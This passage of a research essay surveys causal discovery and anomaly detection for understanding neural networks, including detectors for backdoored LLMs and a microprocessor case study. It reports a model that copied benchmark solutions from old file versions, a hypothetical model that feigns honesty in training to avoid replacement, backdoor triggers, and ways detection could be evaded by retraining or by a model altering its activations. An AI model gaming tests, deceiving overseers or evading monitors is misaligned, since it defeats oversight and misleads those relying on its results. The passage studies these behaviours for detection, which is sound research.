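The method fails if XOR replaces OR, so that Z is 1 only when the coins differ. Given Z = 1, X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every pair of variables looks independent, so the PC algorithm deletes all three links, although X and Y together determine Z completely. A test on all three at once would detect the relationship. But any two of them determine the third, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) shows that the effect can't be identified without further information. Testing triples also takes far more computation than testing pairs, because a vector of 4,096 numbers has 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples.

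A neural network could easily need to compute XOR. In chess, for example, a square is dark if its row and column numbers are both odd or both even, and light otherwise, so neither number alone reveals the colour.

### Do the assumptions hold inside a network?

The PC algorithm assumes no hidden common causes and that the data are faithful to the causal graph. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the arrows in the graph imply it. XOR violates this, and so do causal paths that cancel out. In an example that Marx and colleagues cite, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were equal, taking the pill would appear unrelated to thrombosis.

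*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that unfaithful distributions are atypical among those that fit a given graph, so exact cancellation would be a coincidence. With limited data, though, a near-cancellation is just as misleading. Simulations in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) indicate that near-violations become much more common as a graph gains more loops, where a loop can follow arrows in either direction. This suggests that measuring more variables may not always make causes easier to identify. A transformer's graph has many such loops because the residual stream lets one layer influence a later one through many paths.

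Determinism is a more serious problem. Each layer's activations are a fixed function of the activations below, and *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains why this misleads the PC algorithm. Suppose X is a number at layer 19, Y is its square at layer 20, and Z is a number at layer 21 that depends on Y. If X is 3, Y must be 9, so once X is known, Y adds no information about Z. The algorithm therefore deletes the real link between Y and Z. It also correctly deletes the link between X and Z, because X affects Z only through Y, and this leaves Z with no causes.

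The input tokens determine every activation, so once the input is fixed, no activation varies and every pair counts as independent. An investigator could leave the input and the early layers out of the analysis, but these would then be hidden common causes of everything else.

Statisticians have developed several ways to detect deterministic relations, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), these methods can't distinguish between certain equivalent graphs and don't allow for hidden causes. Another option is to treat a whole vector as one variable, since faithfulness can hold between vectors even when it fails among the numbers inside them, according to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025). In a network, however, one layer's vectors determine the next layer's, so faithfulness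 would fail between vectors too.

Glymour and colleagues also describe methods that use noise to find the direction of causation, even with only two variables. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Whatever X is, Y has two equally likely values. In the other direction, the uncertainty about X depends on Y, since Y = 1 means X must be 1, while Y = 4 means X could be 3 or 4. Assuming that the noise is added independently of the cause, only the true direction fits. This works because the full distribution of two variables can contain information that their correlation leaves out. But a forward pass normally has no random noise for these methods to use.

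A complete recording satisfies the assumption that there are no hidden causes if the investigator only wants to know how raw activations affect one another. But most investigators want to know about features. Sharkey and colleagues explain that individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several kinds of feature, so features have to be extracted with something like an SAE. Any feature that the SAE misses may then be a hidden cause. Suppose a chess network's "knight fork" feature activates both "queen in danger" and "rook in danger". If the SAE misses the fork feature, the other two will be correlated without a recorded cause, and the PC algorithm may draw a link between them. A related algorithm called FCI allows for hidden causes, but often cannot determine whether a link is a direct cause, a hidden common cause or both.

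Partial recordings also omit some raw activations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed small networks of on/off units in which some units went unrecorded. In one five-unit network, each of two hidden units had a fidelity between 0 (guessing) and 1 (always correct). Recordings of any length depended only on the product of the two fidelities, so 0.8 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same data as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit by hand was enough to distinguish cases that the recordings could not.

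The same study gives a good reason to record internal variables. The researchers built two networks, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs were statistically identical at the moment of measurement, so no number of tests on inputs and outputs at that moment could distinguish them. When they also recorded a single internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to favour the correct network by 20 to 1.

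### What is already known about the graph

In most sciences, finding the direction of causation is a large part of the difficulty, but in a transformer the order of the layers determines it. If X is at layer 5, Z at layer 10 and Y at layer 15, Z can't be a common cause of X and Y, because Z is computed after X. This makes it easy to tell the chain from the common cause, even though they produced identical data.

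The architecture and weights reveal even more, because they specify how every raw activation depends on earlier ones. At best, causal discovery on the raw activations would recover these dependencies, which anyone with the model already has. Investigators lack a simpler account of the model's computation in terms of features, including which connections matter on a given input.

The number of variables is another obstacle. Glymour and colleagues say that the PC algorithm can handle at least tens of thousands of variables when each has few links, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) mentions a faster method that researchers have scaled to a million. The 80-layer model has 655,360 residual-stream numbers per token, so two tokens would exceed a million. The model is also very densely connected.

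### Using observation to choose interventions

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the usual reason for studying causes by observation, which is that experiments are often difficult and expensive while passively collected data is abundant. Experiments are easier on neural networks. A researcher can rerun the same input with one activation changed and all the earlier ones identical, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The rerun may well take fewer resources than storing a full recording.

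A researcher can also change many variables at once. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are enough to identify all the causal relations among $N$ variables, provided there are no hidden variables or feedback loops. For 4,096 variables, that means 13 experiments, compared with 4,095 if each randomises only one variable. The figure of 13 is theoretical, because each experiment would need many runs and randomising thousands of activations at once would do the kind of damage that worried NicholasKees and janus.

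Interventions that change only a few activations do less damage, but the researcher then has to decide which ones to change. Observation seems most useful for making that decision. Glymour and colleagues describe a genetics study of which genes affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers. The researchers had measurements of 21,326 genes but only 47 samples, and they used causal discovery to rank the genes by estimated effect. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering time. Nine of the other 20 could be tested in viable mutant plants, and four of those nine also affected it. That success rate is very good for a shortlist drawn from more than 21,000 genes, though it would be poor for a finished causal model.

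Recorded activations can also help researchers interpret an intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. However, the selected neurons' activations barely changed from one question to another, and replacing them with their values from other questions made almost no difference. The model's answer therefore depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to each question.

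### Is there only one explanation to find?

Even a complete recording and unlimited interventions might not lead to a single explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine it uniquely under the model's assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively.

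Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where.

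The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct answer when the rest was removed. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. A match counted as perfect only if copying the neurons' values from one run into another changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so even a strict test based on interventions ruled out neither algorithm.

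Méloux and colleagues repeated the analysis on many other small networks. Fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can easily agree on all of them. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which gives some hope for models that learn many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats a causal match between algorithm and network as necessary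 for a valid interpretation, but argues that researchers need other criteria too.

Yavuz found a related ambiguity in three pretrained language models answering two-step questions. For one question, a model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it could reach the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character into the two-step question usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer. Still, finding one group of neurons that changes an answer doesn't rule out other groups that can change it too.

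Narrower claims are easier to establish. He and colleagues tested claims that a limited number of attention heads, up to a stated maximum, was enough to carry the answer in a given task. A set of heads passed if replacing their outputs with those from another prompt made the model prefer that prompt's answer often enough. Across seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. These results identify heads that carry the answer, but not the algorithm that produces it.

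One example can show that some small set of heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out all the smaller sets. Excluding every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Likewise, it is easier to show that a network sometimes searches than to show that it never does.

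## How would unusual activity be flagged, and would it be search?

He et al. needed up to 45,000 interventions to confirm a single claim, so nobody could examine every response in a large recording that way. An automatic filter would have to select a few responses for closer study. Researchers have tested several methods that could serve as this filter.

Most methods for flagging unusual activity follow the same steps. The investigator chooses a reference distribution, the set of activations to treat as normal, such as those from 100,000 everyday conversations. A scoring rule then scores each new response by how far its activations depart from the reference. The investigator sets a threshold, groups similar responses that score above it, and reads a few from each group.

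To set a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the investigator scores extra ordinary responses and finds the score that one in a thousand exceeds. With 10,000 extra responses, only ten exceed it. Another sample of the same size could easily have seven or thirteen above it, so the true rate remains uncertain.

The reference distribution is harder to choose. If it covers only a few topics, every new topic looks unusual, but if it covers all of a service's traffic, it probably includes some of the behaviour the investigator hopes to catch.

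### Distance from normal activations

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses to detect when a language model is answering by an unreliable method. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, it is

$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. Dividing by the covariance measures each departure against the normal variation in that direction. In the earlier example of topic and plan, where the standard deviations were 10 and 1, a shift of 5 has a distance of 0.5 in the topic direction and 5 in the plan direction. The score can therefore pick up a small change that principal component analysis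 would discard.

Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. If the vectors are 7,168 numbers long, the matrix has 7,168 × 7,169 / 2 distinct entries, or about 25.7 million. With 7,168 or fewer reference vectors, the sample doesn't vary at all in at least one direction. The matrix then has no inverse, and any departure in that direction would count as infinitely unusual. A somewhat larger sample still underestimates the variation in some directions. For normally distributed data, a sample of 14,336 vectors makes the squared distances of new ordinary cases about twice as large as they should be, and a sample of 71,680 makes them about 11 per cent too large. These figures assume independent vectors, but vectors from the same conversation resemble one another, so a recording needs many more of them.

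One way to avoid the problem is to score fewer numbers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* applies the distance to the outputs of probes at each layer instead of the raw activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had too few examples for one of their scores, so they kept only the directions in which the reference examples varied. This makes the calculation possible but discards the directions that normal activations never use, where a new kind of computation might be easiest to see.

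*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reduces each activation to one number, its angle from the direction in which the activations of 200 ordinary prompts vary most. The method flags angles that are improbable for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested it on six small models with 520 harmful prompts and 520 ordinary ones. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the harmful prompts, 87.5 to 92.8 per cent of the flagged prompts were harmful, which implies it flagged about 7 to 13 per cent of the ordinary ones. He also used the harmful prompts to choose the layer, so the results are probably a little optimistic.

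The harmful prompts all had nearly the same angle, which was larger than normal in one family of models and smaller in the other. The angles could be this similar because of shared phrasing as much as shared intent, and the score doesn't separate the two.

### Did the output arise for the usual reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to overcome this by checking whether a model produced an output for an unusual reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the model outputs a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the model outputs the same picture for a different reason.

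ARC frames the problem using a function $f$ that measures some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Researchers first explain why $f(x)$ varies as it does over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input $x^*$, they then ask how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ that explanation accounts for, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average over the trusted set. Whether the method flags an input should depend on whether the model handles it in a new way, not on whether the input itself is unusual. However, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

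Experiments have therefore mostly used statistical outliers rather than explanations. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. They gave the detector only easy questions for Alice as examples of normal cases, then tested whether it could tell hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

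EleutherAI's *mad research update* gives the average AUROC in the original experiment as 0.95, but notes that a detector could succeed just by identifying which name was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by giving each character 16 names and testing on names that were not in the reference data. The Mahalanobis distance then had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The best detection method, which also used the unlabelled test examples, reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

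These averages combine very different results across tasks. For Llama, the detectors' average was between 0.89 and 0.97 on each arithmetic task, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the others. On three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, but the averages there were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

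The detectors could often identify Bob's cases even when Bob and Alice would have given the same answer. Mistral's best score on those questions was 0.93. This resembles what ARC wants, since the output is the same and only the reason differs. But the model has to represent which kind of name it has read, and the detector may be responding to that rather than the faulty rule.

The team also tried scores closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much each attention head influences the answer and flag unusual patterns. According to their *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these consistently beat simpler scores computed only from activations, though they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the simpler scores failed completely. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* describes the Llama results as discouraging, because a model could develop anomalous behaviour of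 practical importance that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. The team lowered the work's priority.

### Differences between models

A reference distribution can also come from another model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model, which may have a hidden behaviour, and an anchor model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on other prompts and add up the remaining differences over all layers:

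$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x) - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert.$$

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to trigger the hidden behaviour, so the anchor doesn't learn it, and the difference should be large when something does trigger it.

The tests covered 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including eight with backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. One model produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. In the eight models with backdoors, the triggers scored about 5 to 67 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Related prompts also scored fairly high, which matters because an investigator wouldn't know the trigger. A group of prompts that merely discussed Harry Potter scored about 3 standard deviations above the average of 518 groups. The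 signal was weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and was below two standard deviations in DeepSeek's model.

Haselhorst and colleagues report rankings and distances, but no detection or false positive rates. They counted a group as unusual if it was in the top 5 per cent, so about 26 of the 518 groups are flagged for every model, even a harmless one.

They also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's, and concluded that a trainer can't hide the backdoor without losing it. Their figures make me less confident of this. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5 per cent, while the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, which could be dangerous. A model might also alter its own activations to avoid detection.

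In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare weights instead. They subtract the weights of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version and find the directions in which fine-tuning changed a layer's output most. They take 20 such directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. As the fine-tuned model runs, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag a response if any token's similarity falls outside the range recorded so far, then widen the range to include it.

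In eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, this method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses when the trigger was present. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary text used to set the ranges. The method did much better with different trigger words. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested it on three models that had been fine-tuned to forget certain subjects, and it flagged 36 to 95 per cent of responses about those subjects.

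For five of the backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler score, the size of the difference in activations between models. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, it caught 97 per cent of triggers in one model but only 12 per cent in another. Haselhorst and colleagues found strong signals in two of the models where this score did badly. That suggests fine-tuning the anchor first helps by removing ordinary differences, although the two studies measure success differently.

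### Differences between groups of runs

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of AI agent runs using the agents' actions instead of activations. It has a language model summarise every action, then converts the summaries into vectors and places them on a two-dimensional map. For each group, such as all the runs of one model, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. A person then reviews actions from the areas where the difference is largest.

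On the programming benchmark Commit0, this revealed that MiniMax-M2.5 had been looking through old versions of the files and copying the code it was supposed to write. The benchmark's maintainers removed the old versions, and the model's score fell from 50 to 19 per cent. Zhong and colleagues report no detection rate, because they leave it to the reviewer to decide what counts as misbehaviour. In three tests, the reviewer had to read about four actions on average to reach a confirmed problem, 6 to 23 times fewer than when reading at random.

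An investigator could make the same comparison with activations, but would lose the summaries, which remove details such as the software project's name so that actions with the same purpose end up close together. Without summaries, the first confirmed problem in one test came at about the 31st action instead of the third. Nobody has a way to remove the topic from an activation vector while keeping the kind of computation.

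| Source | What counts as unusual | Result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | An improbable angle from the main direction of ordinary activations | 90% of harmful prompts caught | About 7–13% |
| Johnston and colleagues | Distance from trusted activations (Mahalanobis) | AUROC 0.82 and 0.74 | Not given |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Difference from a matched anchor model | Backdoor triggers about 5–67 standard deviations above normal | Not given |
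| Zhong and Raghunathan, backdoors | A value outside its past range along a direction of weight change | 67–100% caught | 0.07–0.70% |
| Zhong and Raghunathan, forgotten subjects | The same | 36–95% caught | 0.72–1.79% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Actions more common in one group of runs | First problem within about four actions | Not applicable |

### Rare cases and a million false alarms

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a service produces a billion responses, and one in a million involves the kind of search the investigator is looking for. A detector that catches 99 per cent of these 1,000 cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other responses would give 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need eight or nine years of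 full-time work to check them all.

Most of the detectors described above are worse than this. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss most anomalies. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases both follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of normal cases would catch only 22 per cent of the anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would catch 5 per cent.

Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which performance fell sharply as the target concept became rarer. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most of the targets and most of its alarms are correct. When the share of examples containing the concept fell from half to 1 per cent, the F1 score of SAEs fell from 0.70 to 0.24, and that of principal component analysis fell from 0.70 to 0.04. A concept present in 1 per cent of examples is still 10,000 times more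 common than one present in one in a million.

Running a second detector on the flagged cases could help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 980 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. But detectors that use the same activations probably don't make independent mistakes. Johnston and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a score based on nearby activations and a count of SAE features that had never been active in the reference. All three tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. A useful second check would need other evidence, such as an intervention or a test of the model's behaviour.

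Grouping similar alarms is another way to save time. In one of Hodoscope's tests, the suspicious actions were only 2 per cent of a model's actions, but they formed a cluster that a reviewer could spot in minutes. A reviewer might find the 990 true alarms by reading one response from each cluster if those alarms were similar to one another, but if the model searched for something different each time, the true alarms would be scattered among the false ones.

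Checking many features makes false alarms much more common. If an SAE has a million features, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing its threshold on an ordinary response, about 1,000 features will cross on each response, so practically every response will raise an alarm. The investigator could flag only 0.1 per cent of ordinary responses overall by reducing each feature's chance to one in a billion, but would need several billion ordinary responses to set such a threshold from data.

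A stricter threshold also misses more searches. If a feature followed a bell curve, its threshold would rise from 3.1 standard deviations above the mean to 6.0. If the feature were typically 5 standard deviations above the mean during the search, it would cross the first threshold 97 per cent of the time and the second only 16 per cent. The higher threshold is stricter than necessary if many features rise and fall together, because they then amount to fewer separate tests.

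Zhong and Raghunathan's method deals with multiple testing by widening its ranges as data arrive. If $n$ ordinary responses arrive in random order, the latest has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 0.1 per cent after 2.56 million responses. However, once the range has expanded to include a behaviour, later examples of it may raise no alarm.

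### Unusual is not the same as search

Solving all these statistical problems would let the detector identify unusual activations reliably, but those activations wouldn't necessarily be signs of search. A model may also search all the time, in which case the detector might not flag its search as unusual.

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied planned routinely. A reference distribution drawn from its normal games would therefore include a lot of planning, and a new game in which it planned would look normal. The levels with no player on the board would probably be flagged, but because the player was missing rather than because the agent was planning. An investigator who looked only at flagged activity might never learn that the agent plans.

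Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. If a hidden computation also runs on common inputs, the anchor learns to reproduce it and the difference disappears. This restriction is reasonable for detecting backdoors, which have to be inactive most of the time to stay hidden, but internal search doesn't have to be rare. If varied environments favour search, as Hubinger and colleagues' toy model suggests, the most important search might also be the kind that runs most often.

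Unusual inputs are also likely to cause false alarms. In the EleutherAI experiments, the answer was "true" for almost all of one task's reference examples but "false" for almost all of its test examples. For Mistral, the detectors' average AUROC on this task was 0.52, close to chance. The shift affected every test example, so it probably masked the difference between Alice and Bob.

ARC offers a partial answer to the problem of routine search. Suppose a model cares only about making paperclips and predicts honestly during training because it expects to be replaced otherwise. It reasons strategically throughout training, so this reasoning is part of the reference. But its decision to be honest stays the same, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. If it later starts to lie, its answers vary for a strategic reason, and ARC hopes a detector could notice the change. Such a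 detector would flag the search only when it began to produce something new.

Comparisons can help find routine search if one side searches less than the other. An investigator could compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor into a model, prompts related to the trigger entered the top 5 per cent within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. But to find routine search, the investigator could not first match the checkpoints on ordinary prompts, because matching would remove the signal. Without matching, the comparison would also pick up everything else the model learned between the checkpoints.

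Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis of three ordinary chat models shows what such a comparison might produce. They collected the most extreme responses along each direction of weight change and had a language model describe them. Some descriptions led to real discoveries, such as Qwen's tendency to use emoji, which they confirmed in a separate test. But between 47 and 67 per cent of the descriptions mentioned multilingual text, and most of the reported findings are about subjects and styles of writing. A search routine that the base model had already learned might not appear in the comparison at all.

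Comparing models to flag search also requires one model that searches less. Zhong and colleagues point out that Hodoscope's signal weakens when a behaviour is equally common in every group. Models can also differ for harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues expected any two models with separate instruction training to differ somewhat on sensitive prompts, because the models would handle refusals differently.

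I find it most promising to compare a single model's activations on easy and hard versions of the same problem. This works even if the model searches on every input, as long as it searches more when the problem is harder. However, it is hard to keep everything else the same. In the EleutherAI task about city populations, easy and hard questions separated along the second principal component at layer 16. But the researchers had defined the hard questions as those about smaller cities, so they note that this component may just track population.

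Bush and colleagues avoided most of this problem by lengthening a corridor while keeping the rest of the puzzle similar. This comparison doesn't require deciding beforehand how the network represents a route. But an investigator would have no reason to vary the corridor without already suspecting that the agent plans routes.

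## Why might a complete recording still not be understood?

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the closest existing test of bulk recording. It applies standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip is small enough to record completely and engineers already knew how it worked, which should make it much easier to choose what to examine.

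In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the deadlock in brain research that led to the study. Researchers can't test analysis algorithms without very large recordings, and they can't tell whether the recordings will be useful without working algorithms. A chip avoids this problem because people designed it, so researchers can compare the results with the right answer.

### Every transistor in three games

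An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording used a simulator built from this wiring diagram to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It was slow and had no game controls, so nobody played, and the recordings show only the games starting up.

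Engineering students learn that such a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, it takes them from small stores called registers and passes them to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the analyses would lead to a description like this.

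They first disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. A further 200 were each needed for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) The 186 do simple jobs that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, if Donkey Kong were the only game that had to carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next before its first frame, breaking the carry circuit would stop only Donkey Kong.

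Neuroscientists often plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. Some transistors switched on much more often at particular brightnesses. But none of the five the researchers present has a direct role in setting brightness, and they suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game. The same objection applies to the king-safety probe.

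Other analyses gave results that looked much like brain data. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. Average activity in different areas of the chip had distinct rhythms. These were a side effect of the computation, though neuroscientists might take similar rhythms in a brain as a clue to how its regions communicate.

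Jonas and Kording then looked for causes using Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal, X, helps predict another, Y. The method fits one model that leaves out X's past and one that includes it, then compares the variance of their errors:

$$F_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance without X's past}}{\text{error variance with X's past}}.$$

If including X's past reduces the variance from 4 to 2, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it makes no difference, the score is 0. A positive score doesn't prove that X affects Y. If an unrecorded part of the chip sends an irregular signal to X after one step and to Y after two, X's past will help predict Y even though X doesn't affect Y.

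The researchers applied this method to average activity in five areas whose functions they already knew. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, and that the decoders affect the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it linked two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Their last analysis used all the transistors together. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activity, $X$, as a product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers:

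$$X \approx WH.$$

Here $W$ gives each transistor's share in each of a few components, and $H$ gives each component's strength over time. Jonas and Kording used six components and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. One component followed the clock that synchronizes the chip's parts, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

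### Why this did not explain the chip

The clock and the read-write signal are real and important, so in a sense the factorisation worked. But the clock only determines when transistors switch. An engineer who knew only about these two signals could not explain how the chip adds two numbers or decides which instruction comes next.

An adder that takes two numbers from 0 to 255 has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A table of every transistor's state for every pair would be a complete recording, but the reader would still have to notice that the output is always the sum. That short rule predicts the output in every row and lets an engineer treat the adder as a single part when thinking about the rest of the chip.

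An analysis that looks at pairs of variables could miss a binary adder completely, however long the recording. The lowest digit of the sum is the XOR of the lowest digits of the inputs, so with random inputs it is uncorrelated with either. The same is true of every other digit of the sum except the final carry. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their factorisation captures only linear relationships, and they call for methods that look for a hierarchy of parts within parts.

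*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a scale for judging analyses like these. It runs from results that nobody can interpret, to results that give some intuition, to results clear enough to guide a new experiment, and finally to results that such an experiment confirms. Most of the chip analyses probably only give some intuition, though the tuning curves might have led researchers to run the wrong experiment.

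### Would a neural network be easier?

The chip study has limits that make its result less discouraging. It covered only a few seconds of start-up, which don't use everything a processor can do. The researchers used standard methods and, according to a summary by Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, did not try every method neuroscience has. They did not try sparse autoencoders, for example. The chip is also a general-purpose machine, and the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall is in the game's program. Training puts much of what a neural network can do into its weights, so a recording of the network may reveal more about its task than a recording of the chip does.

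On the other hand, the chip should have been easier in several ways. It has one type of transistor, a clear modular design and no randomness.

Jonas and Kording could replay their simulated chip and alter it at will, as researchers can with a neural network, so this ability is less of an advantage than it seems. They did not control what the chip was computing when they disabled a transistor, and they think they would have learned more if it had been performing one mathematical operation over and over. Researchers can choose a neural network's inputs to get this kind of control, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, but only if they have some guess about what the network computes. Jonas and Kording likewise say they could have searched for the chip's adders if they had known it contained them.

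Engineers who reverse-engineer chips rely on knowing what the parts of chips usually are. *CRESS* (2026) describes how they start from the wiring diagram, divide it into modules, group the wires that jointly carry data and extract the control logic. They can also compare the modules with a library of known ones. At best, they produce a complete functional description that they can verify formally. A complete description of a chip's parts can therefore be enough to understand it, at least for people with this knowledge. Interpretability researchers have documented some recurring circuits in neural networks, but nothing close to a full library.

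In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same chip to test whether a better method could find causes from recordings. To establish the true causal links, they altered each transistor that behaved differently from the others and noted which other transistors changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a transformer on one half of the chip to recognise linked pairs from ordinary recordings, and tested it on the other half.

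Causal links were rare, with only about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of the recording. Wang and Kording therefore scored each method by average precision, which is high only if the true links are near the top of the method's ranking. A random ranking would have scored about 0.01 in that stretch. Over five stretches of Donkey Kong, Granger causality averaged 0.13, no better than plain correlation, while the trained model averaged 0.48. Without further training, the model scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

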